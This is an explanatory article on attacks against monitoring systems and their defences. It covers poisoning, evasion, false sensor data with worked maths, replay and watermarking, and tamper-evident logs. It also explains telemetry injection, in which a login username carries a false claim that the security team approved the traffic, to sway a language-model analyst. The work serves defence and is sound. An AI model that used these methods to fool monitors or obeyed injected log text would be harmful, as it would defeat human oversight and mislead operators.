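# Attacks on AI systems that monitor and analyse other systems, and the defences against them

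## What an analysing system is and where it can be attacked

An analysing system is software that uses data about another system to judge that system's state, for example whether it is under attack, broken down or running normally. The other system, called the monitored system, may be a network, a computer, an industrial plant or a single program. Its telemetry is all the data it sends out about itself, including logs, metrics, traces of program activity and instrument readings. A sensor is any component that produces telemetry, such as a gauge on a tank or a program on a laptop.

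A network intrusion detector, a familiar example of an analysing system, watches traffic for signs of an attack, usually near the border between an organisation's network and the outside world. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it alongside host-based detectors, which watch the processes, files and settings of one computer, and prevention systems, which also try to stop the attacks they find. The bulletin is based on NIST's longer *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which is still the final version. NIST issued a draft revision in 2012 and later retired it unfinished.

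A malware classifier labels files as malicious or benign, having learned the difference from a large collection of labelled files. An industrial anomaly detector models how a physical process normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings depart from that behaviour. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes such detectors at several levels of a plant. Some of the controllers that run pumps and valves carry small pre-trained models, while larger models analyse data from the whole site.

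The newest example is the language-model analyst, a large language model that classifies, summarises or responds to telemetry. In the usual design, which Pandey and Bhujang (2026) describe in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, software retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, puts them into the model's prompt and asks for a label, a summary or a recommendation. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the older DeepLog system learned to predict the next type of log entry and only flagged unexpected entries, and its successors have gradually replaced these flags with explanations in ordinary language.

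Consider an imaginary water utility that has several of these systems. Its storage tank has three level sensors. A controller runs the pump based on their readings, and an anomaly detector compares the three levels with one another and with the flow in and out of the tank. The utility's firewalls, servers and laptops send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management system), where an organisation collects and searches its security logs. An AI analyst, which is a language model, reads the SIEM and may isolate a machine (cut it off from the network). The layout follows the pattern in CISA's guidance, in which predictive models sit close to the machinery and language models sit on the business network, possibly with data exported from the plant. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the water sector's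 information-sharing centre, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems.

### The path from event to response

Suppose somebody on the internet tries to log in to the utility's remote-access server and fails. The attempt is the event. The server's logging software, acting as the sensor, writes a line with the time, the source address and the username the visitor typed. The line crosses the network to the SIEM, which splits it into fields and stores it. Some minutes later, the analyst's software retrieves it with many others and puts them in the model's prompt. The model returns a verdict, perhaps "password guessing, high severity", and a response follows, which may be to message a human or isolate a machine. A tank's water level follows a similar path. A gauge measures it, the plant network carries the reading to a database, and an anomaly detector checks the reading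 and may raise an alarm.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built a working version of such a path around a decoy, a cloud storage folder that no legitimate user has reason to open. The cloud provider records each access, a function groups the records into sessions, and a queue passes each session to a language-model agent, which looks up further records and writes a report. In their tests this process took four to five minutes, most of it a waiting period before the session goes to the agent. The provider's records attribute each action to the temporary credential used to perform it, so grouping on that field would split one intruder's campaign into as many pieces as the intruder has sessions. The agent could then reach a wrong verdict even if nobody had tampered with the system.

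An attacker who does tamper has four points to choose from.

**Training data.** In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a detector learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it by the attacker's control over part of the training set, through adding or altering samples. One variety, the backdoor, requires access twice, first to plant a pattern in the training data and later to show the same pattern to the finished detector. Poisoning can also happen after installation. If the tank's anomaly detector relearns "normal" each month from recent readings, a month of slightly false readings changes what it treats as normal the next month.

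**Live inputs.** Evasion means shaping an input so that an already trained detector misjudges it. The attacker's changes are limited because a disguised malicious program must still run and a disguised packet must still be valid traffic. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods that fool image classifiers often produce impossible examples when applied to network data. In false data injection, the equivalent attack on physical sensors, the attacker alters readings so that they are wrong but consistent with one another, for example by lowering three tank-level readings by the same amount.

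In telemetry injection, the attacker gets text or values of their choosing recorded in the telemetry to sway whatever reads it. In the failed login, the visitor could have typed a sentence in place of a username, saying that the security team had approved this traffic. The server would record the sentence unchanged, and it would appear in the model's prompt next to the evidence of the attack. Unlike evasion, which hides or reshapes the evidence, telemetry injection can leave it in full view and add a false instruction or finding. Pandey and Bhujang list web addresses, browser identifiers, domain-name queries and attempted usernames among the fields open to this. They point out that delivery takes no extra effort from the attacker, because the defender's own policy is to log suspicious traffic.

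It helps to know who supplied each field. The server supplied the time and source address of the login, while the visitor supplied the username. Manivannan and Alharthi distinguish provider-derived fields from client-supplied ones and group their sessions using only provider-derived fields. They also say that client-supplied fields need length limits, escaping and clear delimiters before they reach a model, and that their prototype does not yet apply these.

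**Configuration.** An analysing system's settings include its rules, thresholds, exclusions, data sources, model version and permissions. For a language model, they also include the system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. Adding one exclusion can hide the tank without changing any readings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other cases, in which an attacker might redefine success so that an error code counts as a good result, alter the system prompt in a running server's memory, or replace the model in the internal repository from which all later installations load it.

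An attacker who deletes or rewrites the stored login record before the analyst reads it changes the verdict. Tampering with it afterwards doesn't change the verdict, but it corrupts the audit log that investigators will need later. It may also corrupt the next model, because logs are often used as training data.

Zhang and colleagues propose a check for each kind of tampering: comparing the events a program emitted with those that arrived, verifying signatures on model updates, and watching for changes to the model repository from any account other than the authorised one. Their position paper doesn't measure how well these checks work. Each check also produces another log that needs protection.

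### Three attackers

An attacker's access determines how many of these points they can reach. An outsider can only send traffic. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker of this kind, who has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log once the SIEM has it. This attacker knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere but has not seen its prompt. A second kind of attacker controls a monitored machine and can make it report anything. A third can administer the analyser itself, and could be a dishonest employee, someone who has stolen an administrator's password or a compromised supplier.

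| Attacker | Training data | Live inputs | Configuration | Stored logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends traffic | Only if the detector learns from live traffic | The fields that a visitor fills in | Out of reach | Can add entries, cannot remove them |
| Controls a monitored machine | Whatever that machine contributes | Everything the machine reports from then on | The settings of sensors on that machine | Copies still on the machine |
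| Administers the analyser | Full access | Can disconnect or replace sources | Full access | Full access, unless copies lie elsewhere |

Real attackers do not always fit one row. The intruder in the cloud experiment holds stolen but valid credentials, and so can act inside the account but cannot reach the provider's records. At the utility, somebody who controls one level sensor has a much harder task than somebody who controls all three, although both belong in the middle row. Knowledge is separate from access. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model, its training data and its settings, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and observe the answers. White-box tests assume a lot, but they show how a defence performs in the worst case.

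### Why the analyser lies inside the security boundary

A security boundary encloses the components that must be trustworthy for a security claim to hold. An analysing system might seem to sit outside it. If the utility's analysing system failed, the firewalls and passwords would still work, apparently leaving the utility no worse off than before it bought the system.

This overlooks how people use a verdict. They look where the alarms are, so a false "all clear" takes their attention away from the place that needs it. CISA lists this danger under overreliance, where operators miss safety-critical information because the AI misses it, and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Any claim by the utility that it would notice an intruder in its pump network depends on the sensors, the stored logs, the model and the settings, all of which lie inside the line. Long before language models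 arrived, Radack warned in 2007 that attackers often target intrusion detectors, either to prevent detection or to read the information they hold about the network's weak spots.

Many analysers can also act. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes language-model analysts connected to the SIEM's response engine. These analysts can trigger containment directly, and the log lines they read come partly from the adversary. An attacker no longer has to hide from such a system and can instead try to make it do the damage. For example, forged signs of infection on the utility's pump controller might lead the analyst to isolate the controller.

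*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set the classical standard for a component in this position. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel based its solution on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of permitted accesses. The mechanism must always be invoked, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. If the system has to suspend the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed badly because much of it ran with the memory checks switched off and, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to analyse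 completely.

Of the requirements on this list, a learning system comes closest to meeting the one that it always be invoked, but it still doesn't meet it well. A reference monitor checks each access before it happens, whereas most analysers read about events afterwards, and only those that a sensor recorded. Engineers can narrow the gap by monitoring every machine, checking that the events received match the events sent, and allowing few exclusions.

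Engineers can protect an analysing system's program, model file and settings from tampering as they would any other software, for instance with signatures and a separate management network. They cannot seal off the data, because outsiders may have written some of the training set that determines a learned detector's behaviour, or some of the prompt that partly determines a language model's.

Learning systems plainly fail to meet the demand for complete analysis. GCOS III, with a few hundred thousand instructions, was already too big to analyse completely, and a present-day language model has billions of numerical parameters that a reviewer cannot read as rules. Vassilev and colleagues state that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. One partial exception is randomised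 smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer under random noise. It gives a mathematical guarantee that small enough changes to an input will not change the answer, but typically only for some inputs.

A designer can respond by leaving the model unverified and verifying a smaller control layer around it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* restricts the model to a closed list of audited actions, so it cannot compose its own commands. The utility could let its analyst isolate office laptops but leave the pump controller off the list. This is close to a reference monitor for actions. It limits the harm from a wrong action but does little about a missed attack. If an injected log line leads the model to answer "benign", the control layer receives no request to refuse.

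### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Cryptography can protect the parts of the path that are ordinary data, such as readings in transit, stored logs, settings and model files. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a quite different hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the utility keeps the hash of its detector's settings somewhere safe, it can check later whether the settings have changed. If the hash isn't safe, an attacker who replaces the settings can compute a new hash and replace the stored one too.

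A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. Without the key, an attacker cannot make a valid tag for an altered message. A level sensor could send a MAC with every reading, computed over both the reading and a counter so that the receiver can detect an old reading that is sent again. However, because both ends hold the same key, an attacker who steals it from the receiver can forge the sender's messages.

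Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A supplier can therefore sign a model update once, and every utility can verify it without holding a secret that an attacker could steal. More complex logging schemes build on these tools, for example with keys that change over time or with trees of hashes. None of these methods can show whether a message was true when the key holder made it, so an attacker who controls the computer inside the level sensor can produce a valid MAC for a false level.

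### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions and no others. For example, the proof that nobody can forge a message authentication code (MAC) without the key no longer helps once somebody has copied the key.

Experiments measure how often an attack succeeds against a particular detector, on particular data, with an attacker the researchers designed. High success rates are good evidence of a problem, but low rates are less reliable evidence of safety than they seem, because researchers have often tested defences against weak attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring the attack to each.

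A demonstration against a commercial product shows that something people have bought has a flaw. Anderson saw the limit of such exercises in the "tiger teams" of his day, groups that tried to break into computers for their owners and, as of 1972, had never been known to fail. A break-in proves that the system has a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves its security unknown.

In recorded incidents, attackers often use cruder methods than those in laboratory work. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. But incident reports probably undercount the attacks that matter most for analysing systems, because when an attacker has fully corrupted the system's judgement, the defender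 sees a verdict of "normal" and has no particular reason to investigate.

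## Mathematical limits on detecting false sensor readings and poisoned training data

For some simple detectors, it is possible to work out in advance which false inputs they will classify as "normal". One of the clearest results comes from electricity grids, where control centres combine many meter readings, some of which may be faulty, into one picture of the network. The same result applies to the imaginary utility's tank with very little change.

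### Readings that are wrong but consistent

A control centre can't measure everything it wants to know about a grid, so it estimates the rest. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the standard model

z = Hx + e

where x is a list of the n unknown quantities (the state), z is a list of the m readings, and e is a list of the meters' errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and each row gives the dependence of one reading on the state. The tank has one unknown, the water level, and three gauges that measure it, so H is a column of three ones.

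Because of the errors, usually no value of x fits all the readings. The least-squares estimate x̂ is the value that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx, with more weight on the more accurate meters. Its formula is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W holds the weights. For three equally accurate gauges, x̂ is the average of their readings.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. A broken meter usually disagrees with the others and makes the residual larger. The control centre computes the norm of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared norm divided by their variance follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can choose a tolerable false-alarm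 rate and look up the matching threshold. If the errors of each tank gauge have a standard deviation of 10 cm, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of 30 cm.

Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors c that they would like the estimate to contain, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

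The estimate has moved by c but the residual has not changed, so the false readings pass the test if the true ones would have, however large c is.

| Attacker's action | Readings (m) | Estimated level (m) | Residual norm (m) | Alarm at 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.14 | No |
| Lowers the first reading by 3 m | 2.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Lowers the second and third by 3 m | 5.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.45 | Yes |
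| Lowers all three by 3 m | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.14 | No |

In the last row, the water is still at 5 m, but a controller that receives an estimate of 2 m will keep filling the tank.

Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings at once, including bad readings that are consistent with each other. Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods start by testing the residual norm, so if the norm is small, the rest of the procedure never runs.

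The attack assumes that the estimator's model is linear and that the attacker knows H and can change the readings before the estimator uses them. Power companies usually keep H secret, although Liu and colleagues note that a mapping product lists every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. Keeping H secret would not protect the tank, because anyone would guess that its three gauges measure the same level.

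The proof only covers linear models, such as the simplified "DC" model of a grid, which ignores reactive power. A nonlinear model, z = h(x) + e, is still vulnerable, but the attacker also needs to know the current estimate, x̂. If the attacker added h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, the false state x̂ + c would fit the false readings exactly as well as x̂ fitted the true ones.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct such an attack. For the tank, this means all three gauges. In large grids, an attacker may need far fewer meters than this, because the result covers any choice of meters, including the least useful ones. Each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so most entries of H are zero and some attacks require changing only a few readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the theorem guarantees an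 attack with any 824 meters, but four well-chosen meters were enough.

### Protecting some of the sensors

The utility can rule out undetectable attacks on the tank's readings by protecting just one of its three gauges. Every undetectable change has the form (c, c, c). If the attacker cannot alter the first gauge's reading, the first entry must be zero, so c is zero and the other two readings cannot change undetected either.

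The argument extends to any linear system. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected sensors. To go unnoticed without altering those sensors, the attacker needs a nonzero c with H_P c = 0. If H_P has full column rank, meaning that the protected readings alone could determine every unknown, no such c exists. Otherwise one does, and a = Hc is a working attack that touches no protected sensor. Full column rank of H_P is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent such attacks. Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, state this condition as the protection of a set of "basic measurements". They also consider checking some of the unknown quantities independently.

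The condition is expensive to meet because a system with n unknowns needs at least n protected sensors. Once a suitable set is protected, the other sensors add accuracy and redundancy but no information that the utility strictly needs. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast approximate method for choosing which measurements to protect, since an exact search takes too long on a large grid. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that most earlier work assumed some meters could be protected absolutely. They assume instead that a meter's security depends on how much the defender spends on it, and look for the cheapest adequate defence.

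Meeting the condition also leaves two gaps, both visible in the tank example. In the third row of the table, the attacker has lowered the two unprotected gauges and the alarm sounds, but the protected gauge has the largest residual. A traditional clean-up procedure discards the reading with the largest residual and tries again. Here it would discard the protected gauge's reading and accept a level of 2 m, because the other two gauges agree. To prevent this, the utility has to specify in the software which gauge it protected.

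Small errors can also go undetected. With the threshold at 30 cm, an attacker who lowers the two unprotected readings by 32 cm moves the estimate by about 21 cm without setting off the alarm. A single error of that size may not matter, but it could if the error can grow.

### Errors that build up over time

The utility's anomaly detector also checks each reported level against the level expected from the previous reading and the flow in and out of the tank. It calculates the expected level by dividing the net inflow since the previous reading by the tank's area and adding the result to the previous level. The residual is the difference between the reported and expected levels. A sudden 3 m drop with no matching outflow would produce a large residual, even if all three level gauges agreed. To avoid detection, an attacker who can't also falsify the flow readings has to change the reported level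 gradually.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied how much damage such an attacker can do. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls a sensor and knows the physical model, the statistical test and the threshold. They compare a stateless test, which judges each residual alone, with stateful tests, which keep a record of past residuals. A common stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It starts at S = 0 and, after each residual r, replaces S with

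max(0, S + |r| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. Engineers have to set the constant δ, an allowance for ordinary noise, above the average size of the residual in normal operation, or S would climb even without an attack.

The best attack on a stateless test is to report a level just inside the threshold every time. Each new prediction starts from the last false level, so the errors add up, and after N readings the reported level can be wrong by Nτ. An attacker facing CUSUM can make one large error, which brings S up to its threshold. After that, each reading can add only δ, for a total of τ + Nδ.

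Suppose the tank reports once a minute, the stateless threshold is 5 cm, and the CUSUM test uses δ = 0.5 cm and τ = 10 cm. After an hour, the reported level could be wrong by 3 m under the stateless test and by 40 cm under CUSUM. An error of 3 m would take nearly ten hours under CUSUM. These figures assume that the flow readings are true and that the detector computes each prediction directly from the last reported level.

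CUSUM slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The delay is enough if another check finds the false readings before they cause damage. If the pump normally stops when the water is 50 cm below the rim, the attacker needs an error of 50 cm to make the tank overflow, which takes 10 minutes under the stateless test and 80 minutes under CUSUM. An employee who checks the level by hand every hour would be too late under the stateless test but in time under CUSUM. Better instruments and physical models also help, because they allow a smaller δ.

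Security researchers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina and colleagues argue that this score is useless against an attacker who adapts to every threshold, because the detector will catch none of these attacks by design. They instead plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause undetected against the expected time between false alarms. By that measure, stateful tests did better than stateless ones in a water-treatment testbed. They also found that undetected attacks were harder to carry out on pumps and valves than on sensors, because the attacker can't predict exactly how the physical process will respond to a false command.

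### Replayed readings and secret watermarks

An attacker who doesn't know the physical model can record the sensors during normal operation and replay the recording later. The Stuxnet worm did this with 21 seconds of readings, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016). The replayed values have the right noise and the right relations to one another because they are real measurements from earlier. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that this gives the attacker statistically correct readings while they send damaging commands to the plant.

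The detector compares the readings with the controller's latest commands, but this doesn't expose the replay because the controller bases its commands on the same readings. If it receives last Tuesday's readings, it will issue roughly last Tuesday's commands, and these will match the readings.

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, published in 2009, was to add a small random signal to the controller's commands and keep it secret. This signal is called a watermark. Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and let w be the random addition to its current command. In normal running the detector knows w and includes its effect in the prediction, so the residual contains only ordinary error. During a replay, the readings contain the effect of the old addition, w′, while the prediction contains the effect of the new one. If g is the change in level caused by one unit of command, then

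residual = g(w′ − w) + ordinary error

The two additions are independent, so the variance of the residual rises by 2g² times the variance of the watermark. If the watermark typically moves the level by 1 cm between readings and the ordinary error is also about 1 cm, a replay triples the variance. This increase would be hard to detect from one reading but would soon become clear over a series of them.

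This calculation assumes a controller that uses only the latest reading. Mo and Sinopoli describe a more general setting in the abstract of a talk for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a University of California series. The plant is linear and doesn't change over time, its noise is Gaussian, and it has a standard controller that balances accuracy against effort. The detector is a chi-squared test like the grid's. The attacker doesn't know the system's dynamics but expects it to stay in a steady state during the attack. They also derive the conditions under which a replay would work, since a replay would be detectable in some systems even without a watermark.

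The watermark constantly keeps the level slightly unsteady and makes the pump work a little harder. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that engineers can calculate both this loss of performance and the change in the residual exactly for linear systems, but that the methods are hard to extend to nonlinear ones. Varying the watermark's strength can reduce the loss. *DynaMark* (2025), which deals with machine tools, uses reinforcement learning to train a program to adjust the strength to operating conditions and to the detector's confidence that an attack is under way.

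Watermarking depends on secrecy. An attacker who can read the watermarked commands and has worked out how the plant responds can calculate the expected sensor readings and report those. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and Garcı́a-Alfaro, 2016) re-examined Mo and Sinopoli's scheme and found that it fails against attackers who infer the system model. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that passive detectors, which only process the data they receive, can also be ineffective against attackers who know the model and control enough of the inputs and outputs. A watermark at least forces such attackers to obtain the current commands as well.

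A watermark also can't reveal a constant error. If an attacker subtracts 3 m from each live reading, the altered readings still rise and fall with the pump. The detector would detect the jump when the attack began, but the attacker could introduce the error gradually, within the limits described above. A successful watermark test is evidence that the readings respond to current commands, but not that the reported level is correct.

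### Forged messages and deceived sensors

If an attacker has access only to the network, the tank's gauges could attach a message authentication code and a counter to each reading. This is a better defence than a watermark against both replay and false data injection, uses far fewer resources, and doesn't disturb the pump.

But a MAC doesn't help if the attacker controls the gauge, or if the gauge works correctly but somebody has changed what it measures, for example by moving a level probe from the tank into a bucket. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore treat secure control as a different problem from securing the communication network, and their later paper *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense* deals with sensors that report false measurements.

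Because of this distinction, whether a sensor counts as "protected" in the condition on H_P depends on the attacker. A MAC protects a gauge's readings against tampering on the network, so the utility can include the gauge's row in H_P when the attacker has only network access. To include it against someone who can physically reach the gauge, the utility must also guard the gauge itself. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change a protected reading, and engineers have to show separately that this is true.

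Physical evidence is more useful here than cryptography. The level in a bucket doesn't respond to the pump, so a watermark or a comparison with the flow readings would expose the false reading. Gauges that work on different principles and sit in different places also help, because one trick is less likely to deceive them all.

### How far poisoned data can move a detector

All the detectors above compare readings with a model that the attacker can't change, such as the matrix H or the equation for the flow of water. Network traffic has no such equation, so the detector has to learn what is normal from past data. If it keeps learning, an attacker can contribute to that data.

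*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much an attacker gains by poisoning the training data of one simple detector. The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point in space, and computes the centroid, or average, of n training points. It accepts new points within a distance r of the centroid, flags the rest, and updates the centroid with each point it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious point far beyond this distance. If that point is 4r from the original centroid, for instance, the attacker must move the centroid 3r towards it.

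Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centroid, and can add points but not change or delete old ones. They also assume at first that the attacker supplies every new point. The attacker's best strategy is then to place each point at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, the centroid moves a little, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge.

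How fast this works depends on what the detector remembers. If it keeps every point, the first attacker point is one of n + 1 and moves the centroid by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points the displacement D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points, or about 19,000 to move three radii when n = 1,000. The number grows exponentially with distance because each point the attacker adds gives the next one less influence. Kloft and Laskov credit this surprisingly optimistic result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and give their own proof.

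A detector that never discards old points can't adapt when normal behaviour changes, so many detectors keep a fixed number of points and drop one whenever they add one. In the simplest version, the detector removes a point at the current centroid instead of one of the actual data points. Each attacker point then moves the centroid by the same distance, r/n, so D = i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centroid three radii takes only 3,000 attacker points. If the detector drops a point at random, the same formula holds on average.

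Most engineers would drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov call this "essentially equivalent" to dropping the average, and in both cases the displacement grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacker points. But dropping the oldest point lets the attacker move the centroid faster. Once attacker points fill the window, the centroid lies about halfway between the oldest and the newest of them. The newest is one radius ahead of the centroid, so the oldest is about one radius behind, and replacing the whole window moves the centroid by about two radii, compared with one when the average is dropped. Starting from 1,000 legitimate points centred on the original centroid, the attacker needs about 1,670 points to move the centroid three radii.

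| What the detector forgets | Displacement after i attacker points, in radii | Points needed for three radii, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most ln(1 + i/n) | About 19,000 |
| The current average | i/n | 3,000 |
| A random point | i/n on average | About 3,000 |
| The oldest point | Approaches 2 per n points | About 1,670 |

If the utility's detector learned from one reading a minute, 19,000 points would take 13 days, 3,000 about two days and 1,670 just over one day. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the training data. In simulations, the attack still progressed linearly, and in high-dimensional spaces it was faster than when the detector dropped the average.

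A larger window slows all of these attacks in proportion to its size. Retraining in batches doesn't prevent them. If the detector retrains once a month on only that month's accepted readings, an attacker who controls all the readings can place them at the edge of the sphere and move the centroid by one radius a month.

The outlook is much better if the attacker supplies only some of the data. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and the detector drops the current average. On average, the attacker's points push the centroid outwards by ν/n radii per step. The legitimate points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n, a force that grows with the displacement. The two balance when

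D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centroid by about a twentieth of a radius, and one with half of it by one radius. Moving it three radii requires at least three quarters of the data. With a large window, the actual displacement stays close to the expected one. This is a stronger guarantee than remembering everything, which makes the attack slow but never impossible.

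It also needs more assumptions. The legitimate points must be independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, their average must be the original centroid, and they must all lie within the original sphere. The assumption of an unchanging distribution fits poorly with the reason for using a fixed window, which is that normal behaviour changes. The proof also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every legitimate point during the attack, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". In practice, as the sphere moves, some legitimate points fall outside it, the detector stops learning from them, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises.

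To remove that last assumption, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If the share of legitimate points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator stops the learning and restores an earlier, safe version. They also assume that legitimate points are spread symmetrically around the centre. The bound then becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

which for ν = 5% and α = 1% is 0.063 instead of 0.053. The safeguard costs little in theory, but somebody has to investigate enough alarms to know how many are false, and the utility needs a saved version that it knows to be clean.

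The defender also can't always assume that the share ν is limited. Kloft and Laskov consider a limit natural because an attacker may find it difficult to outnumber ordinary traffic. That is plausible for a busy website, but less so for a server that receives a few hundred requests a day, where an outsider could easily send most of the training data. Capping how many points the detector learns from any one source would help, as long as the attacker can't pose as many sources. At the tank, if the detector pools the readings of all three gauges, an attacker who controls one gauge supplies a third of the data and can move the centroid by at most half a radius on average. An attacker who controls all three supplies all the data, and there is then no limit on how far the centroid can move.

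## What a tamper-evident log can and cannot prove

Investigators read the logs after a break-in to find out what happened, so an intruder has a good reason to alter them before then. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* notes that an experienced attacker's first target is often the logging system. Suppose an intruder has taken full control of the utility's remote-access server. They can edit every file on it, including the log of how they got in, and read every key in its memory. If the server tags its log entries with MACs under one fixed key, the intruder can compute valid tags for any version of the log they write.

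The simplest defence is to send each entry to another machine as soon as the server writes it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, say that a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine avoids the problem of protecting logs on an untrusted one. But connections fail, and some devices are offline for days. Cryptography can help protect the entries that are still on the original machine when an intruder arrives.

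### Keys that change after every entry

Bellare and Yee proposed the basic idea in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. A log has forward integrity if an intruder who steals the current key still can't forge entries from before the theft. Schneier and Kelsey published a detailed scheme of this kind the following year. The server and a trusted verifier on another machine begin with the same secret key, A₁. When the server writes its third entry, for example, it does the following:

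1. It computes a running hash that depends on every entry so far, Y₃ = hash(Y₂, entry 3).
2. It tags the running hash with the current key, Z₃ = MAC(A₃, Y₃), and stores Y₃ and Z₃ with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, A₄ = hash(A₃).
4. It erases A₃.

Anyone who has A₃ can compute A₄, but nobody knows a practical way to get from A₄ back to A₃. The verifier still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag, while an intruder on the server finds only the current key. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from A₃, which stops the intruder from reading old entries. The verifier can give an auditor the decryption keys for selected entries without letting the auditor change anything.

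The scheme depends on the server erasing its old keys, including any copies in backups. Even if it does, an intruder who takes over between steps 2 and 4 gets A₃ and can rewrite the third entry. Bellare and Yee's design changes the key once per time period, so an intruder gets the current period's key and can rewrite every entry from that period.

### A five-entry log

Suppose the server's first three entries are a failed login at 02:10, another at 02:11 and a successful login from an unfamiliar address at 02:14. The intruder gains full control of the server just before it writes its fourth entry. They find A₄ in memory and can compute A₅ from it, but A₁, A₂ and A₃ are gone. The log later reaches the verifier.

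| Intruder's change | Verifier checks every tag | Verifier checks only the last tag |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites entry 3 as a failed login | Caught | Missed |
| Swaps entries 1 and 2 | Caught | Missed |
| Removes entry 2 and closes the gap | Caught | Missed |
| Writes false events as entries 4 and 5 | Missed | Missed |
| Deletes everything after entry 2 | Missed, unless the verifier expects more entries | Missed, unless the verifier expects more entries |

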